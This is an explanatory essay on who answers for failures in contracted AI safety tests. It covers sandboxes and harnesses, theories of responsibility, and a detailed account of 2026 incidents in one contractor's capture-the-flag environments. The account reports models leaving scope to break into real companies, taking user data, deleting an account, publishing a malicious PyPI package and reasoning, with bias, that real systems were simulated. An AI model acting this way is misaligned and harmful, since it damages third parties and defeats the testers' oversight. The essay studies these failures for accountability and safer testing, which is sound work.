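# Who answers for AI safety tests run by contractors, non-specialists and automated pipelines

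## The parties to an AI safety test and the kinds of responsibility they can hold

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Testers usually give the model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some evaluations measure ability in a dangerous field such as hacking or biology, and others look for bad behaviour such as lying. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* also describes evaluations of a company's own safety procedures. The results guide repeated rounds of fixes and testing, which end in a decision on whether to release the model.

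The company that builds a model, the developer, rarely does all of the safety testing alone. It pays specialist firms to build test environments, brings in outsiders to attack the model by hand, works with government institutes, and uses software to run and mark large numbers of tests. When a test harms someone, or gives a wrong result that nobody notices, it is often unclear which of the several organisations involved has to answer for it.

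### A capture-the-flag test

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could break into a company's network. It hires an evaluation contractor, an outside firm that builds or runs tests for pay. The contractor builds an imitation network of five virtual machines for a made-up firm, with staff accounts, a web server and a weak password. An engineer hides a file on the last machine containing a random string of characters, called the flag. If the model returns the right string, it has found its way in. Security trainers use the same game, called capture-the-flag, to teach human experts.

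Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs act as adversaries and try to make a system fail. Unlike the capture-the-flag test, where the model is the attacker, red-teaming would target the model itself. For example, a red-teamer might pose as a criminal and try to persuade the public version to carry out a break-in that it should refuse.

A language model only produces text, so it needs a harness, which is software that gives the model its task and tools and records what it does. The model writes a command, the harness runs it on the network and returns the result, and this repeats until the model finds the flag or runs out of time. The five machines sit in a sandbox, a computing environment that its builders intend to isolate from all other systems. The harness does not enforce that isolation by itself. If somebody has left a route to the internet open, the harness can send commands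 to real addresses just as it does to fake ones.

The scope is the written statement of which targets and actions the test permits, and it is easy to write badly. In evaluations that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reviewed in July 2026, the prompt told Claude that it had no internet access but set no limits on where it could look for the flag. The prompt described the environment without restricting targets, so if the description was false, no rule limited what Claude could target. It was false in several tests run with the contractor Irregular. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the environment connected to the internet.

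Because a model's output varies from run to run, testers repeat the task many times. Each run leaves a transcript, which Anthropic's engineers define as the complete record of an attempt, including outputs, tool use, reasoning and intermediate results. A grader then scores some aspect of the attempt. The grader for the flag can be a single line of code that compares two strings. Checking whether the model stayed within scope along the way is harder and requires a person or an automated system to read the transcript.

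Public versions of a model often carry filters that block requests for help with hacking. With the filters on, a low score may reflect the filters rather than the model's skill, so developers often switch them off for the test, a practice called reduced-safeguard testing. The sandbox then matters much more. Forkast, a news site, points out that if the filters are off and a faulty environment allows live internet access, nothing distinguishes the model's pursuit of the flag from a real attack.

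### Who takes part, and why developers delegate

In the example, the developer owns the model and commissions the test, and the contractor supplies the network. A tester is anyone who carries out test work, whether an employee, a contract worker or a volunteer. Here the tester is the engineer who configures the machines and starts the runs. An automated pipeline, which may do much of the remaining work, is a chain of programs, often including other models, that writes, runs, grades or summarises tests. A government institute may examine the same model with its own staff. An outside assessor is an organisation that judges a developer's models or safety practices and gives its own conclusion.

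These roles overlap in practice. At a workshop in October 2024, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI described three ways outsiders tested the company's models: a network of external red-teamers, specialist assessment by partners such as AI safety institutes, and independent research on evaluation methods, some of it with OpenAI's funding (Stanford HAI, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, 2024). Contractors and assessors are especially hard to tell apart. Anthropic has described its external partners both as firms that create and help to run its cybersecurity evaluations and as a source of independent assessment, but a firm that does both is partly assessing its own product.

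Developers give two good reasons for using outside testers. The first is expertise, since a biology laboratory or a hacking firm knows ways to probe a model that its builders would not think of. The second is independence. Rumman Chowdhury, then chief executive of the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, complained at the same workshop that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", which in her view biases the results.

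Reviewers tend to use software when there are too many test transcripts for people to read. Anthropic's review in July covered 141,006 evaluation runs. At ten minutes a transcript, one person would need nearly twelve working years to read them all. The company used an AI agent to search them and later reported that the search had missed a set of transcripts that belonged in the review.

Tight deadlines have the same effect, because a team with only a few days has little choice but to use existing environments and graders. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to evaluate the Astra model before release. NPR found that it got four and had cut down its assessment. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard adopted by several evaluation organisations, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A shortage of time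 therefore makes delegation attractive but also weakens the expert judgement the developer hoped to get from it.

### Four things that people call responsibility

Suppose the contractor's freelance engineer leaves one network route open, and the model uses it to take data from a real company. Asking who is responsible could mean at least four different things here.

The engineer did the task. The contractor's duty officer supervised it, a job that included checking the settings and watching the run. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can impose consequences. It may well rest with an executive at the developer, who approved a test with the filters off and must now answer to the board. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for a harm or be punished for it. A court might hold the contractor liable as a company, and the contract might then shift the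 cost to another party. A company can owe compensation for a mistake that none of its executives made, and the engineer can lose the job without owing the victim anything.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often confuse responsibility with liability, and that asking only who is liable leaves out much else of value, above all the duty to answer for what one did. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, distinguishes non-legal kinds of responsibility: causal (having played a part in the events), moral (being a fair candidate for blame or praise) and role (the duties of a position). If a scientist stumbles because a fly gets into her eye, and drops a glass tube containing a toxin that kills her colleagues, she caused the deaths but is not to blame for them. She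 would be to blame if it had been her job to make sure the room was properly sealed and she had neglected it. By that reasoning, a duty officer who never checked the network may deserve more blame than an engineer whose hand slipped.

### The problem of many hands

Working out who is responsible gets harder as more people are involved. The political theorist Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, gave this difficulty its usual name, the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to assign moral responsibility to any of them. The handbook chapter illustrates the problem with the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized outside Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crewman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the ship's design was unstable.

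The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), Nissenbaum among them, restate her argument that it is one of four barriers to accountability in computing. The other three are that developers can dismiss errors as unavoidable bugs, people can blame the computer as if it were a moral actor, and the industry can own software while refusing liability for it. All four could arise after a failed capture-the-flag test. Many people may have contributed to the failure, and they could call a misconfiguration unavoidable, say the model exceeded its instructions, or point to a contract that disclaims liability for the damage.

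Thompson replies that individuals can be held responsible more often than this suggests. He asks whether each person's act or omission contributed to the outcome and whether that person could have done otherwise. He rejects the usual shortcuts of holding the person at the top responsible or holding everybody responsible. His later essay, *Designing Responsibility* (2017), rejects excuses that officials offer. "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" cannot be valid, because everyone else could say the same and nobody would be responsible. Ignorance is also no excuse when a competent official should have expected mistakes of that kind, as when a crew has strong incentives to finish a job as fast as possible. A testing team with four days before a product launch has similar incentives.

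He also recommends describing the outcome narrowly. No single party is responsible for a real company getting hacked, but one may well be responsible for not checking the network for a route out before the filters went off.

Thompson concedes that after a large disaster the faults of all the individuals, added together, can still look small beside the harm. To cover the remainder, he proposes naming particular people in advance as overseers, with a duty to watch how the organisation works and to change it or press for changes. If they neglect that duty, it will be clear whom to blame next time. He admits that overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, which are hard to combine because people mostly learn how an organisation works by belonging to it. Delegated testing is harder still to oversee, because the weak point tends to be what each of two firms assumed the other had checked,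 and an overseer at either firm can redesign only half of the arrangement.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, makes the more radical claim that nobody is responsible for what some machines do. The argument starts from the principle that people answer only for what they can control. This principle works well for an ordinary machine. The manual states what the machine will do, so the operator answers for normal use and the manufacturer for defects. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is to blame, unless the candle exploded, in which case the maker is.

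A machine that learns while it operates does not fit this scheme. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this and the building's owner did not command it, so nobody had enough control to be justly held responsible. Society can either stop using such machines, which Matthias thinks is unrealistic, or accept this responsibility gap. In the ferry case, several people were at fault and the difficulty was working out who and how much, whereas in the lift case, if Matthias is right, nobody was at fault.

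Matthias's argument only partly fits a capture-the-flag test because, unlike the lift, a model under test does not normally alter its own parameters during the run. But he also argues from a point that does apply to the test, that nobody can tell what a neural network has learned by inspecting it, and its operators can only try inputs and watch the outputs.

The main reply is that responsibility does not require control at the moment of the accident. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of a driver who knows he has epilepsy, drives anyway, has a seizure and injures a cyclist. He could not control the car during the seizure, but he is still answerable because he knew the risk and chose to take it. The same holds for anyone who uses an autonomous system, because the kinds of accident it may cause are foreseeable even when the particular accident is not, and users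 should think about them beforehand. The chapter allows that there may be a responsibility gap when the consequences were unforeseeable.

This reply seems decisive for the hacking test. A developer commissions the test because it suspects that the model can break into computers, so it should expect a break-in. Matthias's claim is stronger for open-ended red-teaming, which looks for risks nobody has listed yet, though even there the people who start the exercise know that it may produce surprises. The chapter also argues that a responsibility gap would matter less than people suppose, because engineers can prevent a repeat without anyone being punished. This argument is weaker, since preventing a repeat does little for the company whose data the model took.

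### Writing the division down

Identifying the people who knowingly take a risk beforehand helps to hold them accountable for it. Project managers do this with a responsibility assignment matrix, a grid that lists pieces of work along one side and the people involved along the other. Each cell usually holds one of four letters. R (responsible) marks whoever does the work, A (accountable) marks whoever approves it and answers for the result, C (consulted) marks people who give advice beforehand, and I (informed) marks people who are only told what was decided. By convention, each piece of work has exactly one A.

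Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, build such a matrix into a method for outsiders to examine an AI system and how an organisation made it. Their matrix has six groups of people (leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and affected communities) and five stages, from the first idea to monitoring after launch. They leave the cells open because the right entries differ from system to system. The examiner uses the matrix to guide interviews, and asks a group more questions where it usually carries more responsibility, as developers do for statistical modelling. The examiner grades the process and its results on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading", and writes a report with recommendations.

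The evidence for the method is preliminary. Kim and colleagues tried it on two systems, a document-tagging tool at a large private firm and a housing-allocation tool at a public agency, and interviewed six experts. Several people who had worked on those systems held more than one role, which blurs the distinctions between the grid's columns. One expert thought the framework less applicable to general-purpose AI, the kind of model that developers send out for safety testing. The framework also fits delegated testing poorly because it groups testing experts and auditors with the people who bring a system into service. The grid therefore cannot show a disagreement between a contractor and a developer about who was supposed to seal a network.

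A grid for the capture-the-flag test therefore needs the parties to the test as its entries. One workable division, for a contractor that hosts the network itself, looks like this:

| Decision | Responsible | Accountable | Consulted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose: what the test should find out | Developer's safety team | Developer | Outside assessor | Contractor |
| Scope: permitted targets and actions | Contractor | Developer | Tester | Outside assessor |
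| Environment: building and sealing the network | Tester | Contractor | Developer | Outside assessor |
| Safeguards: which filters to switch off | Developer's safety team | Developer | Contractor | Tester |
| Execution: starting and stopping runs | Tester and automated pipeline | Contractor | Developer | Outside assessor |
| Monitoring: watching runs and raising the alarm | Contractor's duty officer | Developer | Tester | Outside assessor |
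| Grading: deciding what counts as a pass | Automated pipeline | Contractor | Tester | Developer |
| Release: whether to publish the model | Developer's safety team | Developer | Outside assessor and government institute | Contractor |

In another possible division, a government institute that tests the model on its own machines would take the contractor's place in most rows. The automated pipeline, however, can appear only in the "responsible" column. It can run and score a test, but nobody can hold it accountable, since no penalty or reproach would affect it.

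The environment and safeguards rows need the closest look. The developer answers for switching off the filters and the contractor answers for sealing the network, but switching off the filters is safe only if the network has been properly sealed. Each party can fill in its own row correctly and still leave out the check that the network is sealed before the filters go off. Adding a ninth row for that check, with one name under "accountable", would prevent this.

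## The 2026 incidents in one contractor's test environment

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each confirmed that at least one of its models had broken into real computer systems during a hacking test. The same contractor, Irregular, had built the test environment in every case. In the tests that Anthropic and OpenAI described, the misuse filters were off and the models had been told they were offline, but the network was open and no check had caught this.

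Irregular, a startup based in Tel Aviv, has roughly 45 employees and has raised roughly $80 million from venture capital firms, according to Frenkel's New York Times article *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* In a typical job, the company tells a model to carry out a cyberattack, scores the attempt and recommends safeguards to the developer.

### How the firms found out

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the break-ins while they were happening. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed an unrelated incident in which its models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic responded by searching its old transcripts for runs in which Claude had reached the internet from a test that should have been offline.

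According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the search began on July 23, and the company stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By July 24 it had found three incidents, involving six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. On July 27 it notified Irregular and contacted the three organisations whose systems Claude had entered. It could reach only two of them at first, and neither had detected an intruder.

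Two days later, according to OpenAI (2026), Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had been involved too. OpenAI therefore learned of a break-in by its model from a contractor, which had learned of the open network from one of OpenAI's competitors.

### What the models did

In the incident that Anthropic considered the most serious of the three at the time, Irregular had invented a target company whose name matched a real company's web domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to get the flag from the simulated company, found the real company's website and broke into it with basic techniques. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live production data. Anthropic later examined one of these runs more closely and found that the model had also downloaded users' email addresses and chat histories and deleted a user account.

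Claude Mythos 5 caused the second incident. A document in the fictional scenario contained instructions for the target's staff to install a software package that did not exist. The model published a harmful package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI removed it within an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that routinely scan new packages. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into that company's database.

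In the third incident, the environment shut down the target machine after 24 hours, as configured. An unreleased model that Anthropic uses for research then scanned roughly 9,000 possible substitutes and broke into an unrelated company's systems. It stopped after identifying the company, in its written reasoning, as real and outside the exercise.

The transcripts that Anthropic's first search had missed contained a fourth incident, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's harness made the command for doing so fail. The model tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it found a way onto the internet, took control of an outside organisation's machine and read one person's personal information. Anthropic says only that the same partner built all four evaluations. SC Media's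 *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* names the partner as Irregular.

The other developers have published much less. OpenAI describes the same kind of name collision, in which one of its models exploited a real website whose domain matched the fictional target, then found and used credentials to operate it. Meta said its models had breached another organisation in a similar way but gave no further details. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026), citing a Bloomberg story, reports that Google confirmed its Gemini model had broken into three company systems in May.

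These can't be added up, because some of the victims may be the same. Irregular says the name collision involved "a few of our customers". Opus 4.7 found user accounts in the real company's system with "ctf" (the usual abbreviation for capture-the-flag) in the address, and Anthropic suspects other AI models left them there. One small company may therefore have had several developers' models in its database without knowing about any of them.

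### Who made which decision

*Addressing Recent Incidents*, which the contractor Irregular published in mid-August, deals mainly with the name collision. Together with the developers' statements, it shows who made most of the decisions that led to the break-ins.

| Decision | Who made it | What the parties say |
|---|---|---|
| Target name | Irregular | They agree. Irregular adds that its background check missed the real domain. |
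| Prompt | Anthropic, for its own tests | They differ. Anthropic: the prompt set no limits on where to look. Irregular: the instructions gave the target's name and internal addresses. |
| Network path | Irregular's environment; nobody names a person or team | They differ. Anthropic: a misunderstanding between the firms, and a misconfiguration. OpenAI: a misconfiguration. Irregular: access "unintentionally made available". |
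| Check of isolation | Nobody claims to have made an adequate one | Anthropic: either firm could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. |
| Switched-off safeguards | The developers | Anthropic and OpenAI: deliberate, to measure the model's underlying ability. Irregular does not discuss it. |
| Transcript review | Both firms | Anthropic: both could have been more thorough. Irregular: there is too much data for manual review alone. |
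| Notification | Anthropic told Irregular and its own models' victims; Irregular told OpenAI | Irregular says it also made sure that affected parties knew. |

The two accounts of the prompt conflict less than they seem to, because a model can be given its target's address without being forbidden to go elsewhere. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions attacking the intended target before it turned to the real company, so it clearly had the right address. Irregular and Anthropic interpret this differently. Irregular stresses that the models went after the real domain without any instruction to do so, which implies that the models strayed. Anthropic says that none of its four prompts stated which systems were in scope, which implies that the prompt writer left something out, and Anthropic calls the prompt its own. OpenAI reports only that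 its models were told they had no internet access, and does not mention scope in Irregular's tests. Outsiders cannot compare the wording, because the only transcript Anthropic had released by September came from the PyPI incident, which used a different scenario.

The explanations for the network path are harder to reconcile. Anthropic uses both the word "misconfiguration", which means that somebody got a setting wrong, and the word "misunderstanding", which means that two parties had different beliefs about what the setting was supposed to be. It also says that neither firm knew the machines were online, but if both thought the network was sealed, it is not clear what they misunderstood. If Irregular had left access on deliberately and assumed that Anthropic knew, that would be a misunderstanding but hardly a misconfiguration. Irregular says that access was unintentional, yet in the same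 post it argues that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access, and promises clearer documentation of each test's setup "to prevent future misunderstandings". The distinction matters because a wrong setting would be mainly the contractor's fault, while both firms would be to blame for failing to agree on the setting.

Neither explanation accounts for the missing check. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, Anthropic concedes that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It also says that its recent security work had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". For the most part, it had only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts after the tests ended.

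Irregular was not in a good position to catch the problem either. It typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of evaluations, which involves at least thousands of simulated attacks. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each took 10 to 34 hours of active work. A firm with 45 employees cannot read all the logs in time. Irregular adds that ordinary monitoring tools are of little use in hacking tests because they flag the permitted attacks along with the forbidden ones.

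Irregular also says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's figures are compatible with this, since six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. But that total includes tests unrelated to Irregular, so the rate in the faulty environments must have been higher. Even this low rate is not very reassuring for a firm that runs so many tests. If a contractor runs 5,000 simulations per job and 1 in 20,000 goes wrong, it will average about one break-in every four jobs.

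### Misunderstanding, oversight, misconfiguration

Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It attributed this to a blameless postmortem culture, in which engineering teams study a failure without looking for a culprit. Anthropic was stating a rule for deciding what to repair without admitting sole responsibility, and the same post lists things that Irregular could have done. The rule is useful for a delegated test because each firm is tempted to wait for the other to fix its half.

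Irregular attributed the clash of names to "human oversight". In AI safety this phrase normally means people supervising a machine, but here it means that somebody overlooked something. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* applied the phrase to the incidents as a whole, which is more than Irregular had admitted. The clash of names explains why the models picked that particular company, but not how they could reach any company at all. On that larger fault, Irregular said only that access had become available unintentionally.

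OpenAI blamed "a misconfiguration in the testing environment" without saying whose it was. Meta told CNN that the cause was "a misconfiguration by Irregular", in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. OpenAI promised to review its approach to outside testing, including how it agrees on scope and handles requests for internet access. However, it based part of its description of the damage on an investigation by Irregular, the contractor whose environment had failed.

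Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, told Frenkel that Irregular had made an error and that the models had then compounded it by acting in powerful and unexpected ways. Yet his company wrote in its post that it found nothing "particularly notable" in any model's behaviour, because the real website was poorly secured and most leading models could have broken into it. Jake Moore, an adviser at the security firm ESET, did not blame the models. ITPro's *Anthropic joins OpenAI in admitting loss of control in cybersecurity tests* quotes him as saying it was "a clear design fault", since a model reaches the outside world only if people give it the means.

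### One issue or several incidents

Irregular opened its post by saying that the later disclosures all concerned the same underlying issue as Anthropic's, that the issue came from a single evaluation scenario, and that these were "not materially separate incidents". It did not say how many incidents there had been. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident" and that Irregular was exploiting the ambiguity. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* collected his objections and those of other security specialists.

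Woodward also thought Irregular had contradicted itself, since it went on to describe internet access as a problem in many different incidents at multiple organisations. "Both cannot be true," he said. This seems a little unfair, because Irregular may have meant the Hugging Face attack and other cases that did not involve its own tests. But he is right to distinguish a cause from an incident. "One issue" and "three incidents" can both be correct, just as one fault can cause three fires if a landlord fits the same faulty boiler in three houses.

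Anthropic says that each of its three incidents involved a different fictional scenario, and the fourth came from yet another challenge, so the claim about a single scenario does not appear to hold. The models also got onto the internet by different routes. Opus 4.7 worked from a machine that was itself online. Mythos 5 got out with credentials it found inside the exercise. The research model and Opus 4.6 went through other machines in the environment that had internet access.

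Irregular's sentence might be accurate if it refers only to the name collision, which could be what OpenAI and Meta had reported, but it would then leave out the PyPI package and the 9,000 scanned targets. If it refers to everything, Anthropic's account contradicts it. A single bad scenario could be one engineer's mistake, but several open routes to the internet in several scenarios suggest that nobody at Irregular was responsible for making sure that a test described as offline really was.

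In its post, Irregular gave three explanations for the clash of names: somebody overlooked it, the real domain was obscure, and new domains appear all the time. Woodward described these as a process failure, an unavoidable limitation and an accident of timing, and said that only one could be the operative cause. The first two could both be true, since a careless check is most likely to miss an obscure domain. But the third would excuse the original check entirely, and Irregular's proposed remedy, checking the names again before every run, directly addresses only that one. Woodward also said that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader", because it gave no dates, named nobody in charge of the fixes and set no criteria for judging them.

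Justin Elze, chief technology officer of the security consultancy TrustedSec, said the difficulty of monitoring test logs, which Irregular had pointed out, seemed like a problem to solve before selling the service. Irregular states that it "ensured that the affected parties were notified", contrary to The Record's report that it had not said whether it had notified the outside victims.

### Seven weeks of disclosures

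Irregular told the developers concerned in late July. Anthropic published its account on July 30, and OpenAI followed on August 4 with a statement that also covered a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute. Meta confirmed its case to CNN on August 5. Google confirmed its case around September 18, just over seven weeks after Anthropic published its account.

Irregular said it had held its mid-August post until "all relevant customers" had commented publicly, out of respect for their own processes. Google had not yet confirmed anything by then. Anyone relying on the post would have concluded that three developers were involved, although Irregular had apparently known for at least two weeks that there were four. The Record had asked whether there were incidents beyond those already announced, and Irregular had declined to say.

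A contractor works with its customers' secrets, so it has good reason to let them speak first. But this arrangement meant that the only firm with a view of all four cases would not say how many there were. Constantin argues that it also distorted the story, because four separate announcements looked like four companies losing control of their models, when much of the trouble lay with one supplier. A developer that read Anthropic's statement on July 30 could have checked its own tests immediately. The companies that had been broken into depended more on prompt notice, and those in Anthropic's cases did not know about the intrusions until Anthropic contacted them.

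### From operational failure to the models' conduct

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (alignment is the degree to which a model behaves as its developers intend). Claude had been told that it was offline and had, "arguably reasonably", mistaken real systems for simulated ones. This explanation attributed the incidents mainly to the prompt and the network. On August 31, the company still cited the operational failure but added two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

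In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on September 9, 2026, Anthropic said it now thought that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards concluding that the internet was simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. Anthropic also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote.

The evidence came mostly from resampling, in which researchers return to a chosen point in a transcript, edit what the model has seen, and run it again from there. Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5. Separate copies of the model, shown the results of its actions one at a time, judged that 79% of those results came from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly recognised such evidence in its reasoning after only 1% of its actions. Researchers then added signs that the internet was real, just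 before the point where the model committed to publishing the package. The model acknowledged in its reasoning that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Telling it outright that the site was live on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package there.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, acknowledged in its reasoning that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. The model acted against the company about 69% of the time. That rate fell to about 23% when the company's system had a notice that access was not permitted, and to zero when the operator forbade access in a note.

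The research model's behavior had seemed reassuring in July because the model stopped on its own. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original outcome may have been lucky. But when the instructions offered a way to end a broken task without penalty, the model used it in every replay within four turns of finding its target gone.

These results suggest that different people could have prevented different incidents. For Opus 4.7, a sentence about scope in the prompt would probably have been enough, and Anthropic was responsible for writing it. A working exit would probably have stopped the research model, and might well have stopped Opus 4.6, which had tried to leave eight times. The exit that didn't work for Opus 4.6 was in Anthropic's harness. It is less clear what would have stopped Mythos 5. Anthropic had suggested in July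 that clear scope instructions would probably have kept Claude off the internet. In the later tests, a reminder of the scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The run lasted nearly 1,900 actions, so a limit in the original prompt could have been much further back. Relying on such a limit is therefore unsafe, although the tests do not prove that it would have failed, since the researchers inserted their reminders when the model was already close to doing harm.

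Anthropic thinks a decision it made long before the test also likely contributed to Mythos 5's unusually bad conduct. The company had trained two versions of the model, one of which included a few exercises designed to teach it appropriate boundaries, such as accepting that a task was impossible. Anthropic chose the version without the exercises, partly because its employees found it much more usable. It is now reasonably confident that leaving them out was a mistake.

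Blaming the model's conduct adds to Anthropic's share of the blame, since Anthropic trained the model and chose to test it with the filters off. Anthropic reports that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth. Irregular's share does not shrink, because Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. But the finding weakens the view that this was only a supplier's mistake. Constantin wrote, ten days after the assessment appeared, that a model behaving aggressively in what it takes to be an exercise is doing what the exercise requires. That hardly describes Opus 4.7, which deleted an account at a company it had called real in its own reasoning.

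Anthropic was examining its own models, and often used other models to grade the results. A company has little reason to exaggerate its product's faults, so the harsher finding is easier to believe. The finding that newer models behave better is more convenient for Anthropic and deserves more caution. In 150 simulated runs of a similar exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82%, against 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only when their reasoning described the situation as fake, as it was in these tests.

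METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is supposed to provide an independent judgement. Anthropic agreed to give it transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information with it. The first agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended, according to Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. METR does not appear to have published any findings on the break-ins by November 5, when it released a report on Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* confirms that this report was separate from the investigation of the break-ins.

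Anthropic's summary of the agreement mentions its own transcripts and staff but not Irregular's network logs or engineers. Without them, METR may struggle to establish who left the network open, or whether anyone at Irregular thought it was meant to be open. Irregular has promised a white paper on how to run such tests safely, including standards for internet access, but in August it gave no publication date. Meta told Frenkel that it would issue "a full retrospective" once it had all the facts.

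## What a contract can hand over and what stays with the developer

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular claims to have adequately checked that the 2026 test networks were offline, and neither has made clear whether their agreement assigned that check to anyone. A contract is the natural place to assign such a duty before a test starts. Drug companies, auditors and banks have delegated risky work for much longer than AI developers have, and the rules in those fields specify what happens when an agreement leaves a duty out.

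### The terms of a delegated test

A company that hires penetration testers to break into its own network usually agrees the ground rules with them in writing. A commentary column in SC Media lists the familiar ones: the targets, the systems that are off limits, the credentials, the stop conditions, a duty to report any real data found, and how evidence is kept and destroyed. A delegated AI test needs all of these and several more, because the attacker is a model whose filters may be off and the contractor often supplies the target.

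| Term | What the parties have to decide | What can happen if they leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which systems the model may attack | The model treats anything it can reach as a target |
| Environment | Who builds the network, what it may connect to and who checks | Each firm assumes that the other sealed it |
| Safeguards | Which filters are off, and for which runs | The model runs with less protection than the developer approved |
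| Credentials | Which passwords and access keys the testers and the model get, and who cancels them | A key to an unreleased model still works after the job ends |
| Stop conditions | What ends a run, and who can end it without asking | An engineer who sees something odd waits for permission |
| Records | What each firm keeps, for how long, and who may read it | Nobody can reconstruct the run |
| Incident notice | What counts as an incident, who must hear of it and how soon | The contractor waits for its customers to speak first |
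| Publication | Who may report the results and name the other party | An unwelcome result stays private |
| Indemnity | Which firm covers the other's losses if an outsider claims compensation | The two firms dispute the bill |

The EU's rules for testing banks show how specific such terms can be. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) requires testers to shut down the channels they used to control their tools, remove any back doors and malware, securely delete the passwords they obtained and tell the bank which accounts they compromised. They must also have kill switches for scope and date. An AI test could apply the same idea by having the harness block any command aimed at an address outside the agreed list, regardless of the model's prompt.

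Good terms on scope are still not enough. The SC Media columnist points out that they all assume the environment behaves as both parties think it does. A contractor's written promise that the environment is isolated gives the developer somebody to complain to afterwards, but it doesn't keep the model off the internet. Somebody has to test the network, and the agreement has to specify who.

### What is public about real agreements

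Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers who give outsiders access to non-public information typically do so through bespoke contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. They add that standards for these relationships are at an early stage, and that a developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. Some of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that assess models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they probably know such contracts first-hand, though their employers would also gain from better terms.

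A few contract terms have become public through interviews and company statements, mostly about time, such as how many days SecureBio or Irregular has for a job. Outsiders do not know the terms that matter after a failure, such as whether Irregular had promised to cover its customers' losses, whether it had to carry insurance, or how quickly it had to report a fault. OpenAI has promised to review how it agrees on scope and internet access with outside testers, which suggests that its earlier agreements left something unsettled, though it is unclear what.

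A firm may reasonably keep prices, details of unreleased models and working attack methods secret. There seems to be less reason to hide the division of duties, since a competitor learns nothing useful from knowing that the contractor checks the firewall. Brundage and colleagues recommend standardised terms of engagement, chiefly so that developers cannot shop around for a favourable assessor. Outsiders could also learn from standard terms what a normal agreement contains, without anyone having to publish a particular one.

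### Drug trials: unwritten duties stay with the sponsor

In a US drug trial, the company testing the drug is the sponsor, and it often hires a contract research organisation (CRO) to do the work. FDAnews' *Sponsors’ Delegation Won’t Transfer Liability to CROs* reports a talk by Elaine Tseng, a partner at the law firm King & Spalding. She said that sponsors once used CROs mainly to monitor trial sites and recruit investigators, but now tend to outsource almost the whole trial. The relationship closely resembles the one between an AI developer and an evaluation contractor.

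Section 312.52 of Title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) allows a sponsor to transfer any or all of its obligations to a contract research organisation, but only in writing. The document must describe each obligation transferred, unless the sponsor is transferring all of them, in which case a general statement is enough. Any obligation that the written description does not cover "shall be deemed not to have been transferred", so a sponsor cannot defend itself by saying that it thought the contractor was handling the matter.

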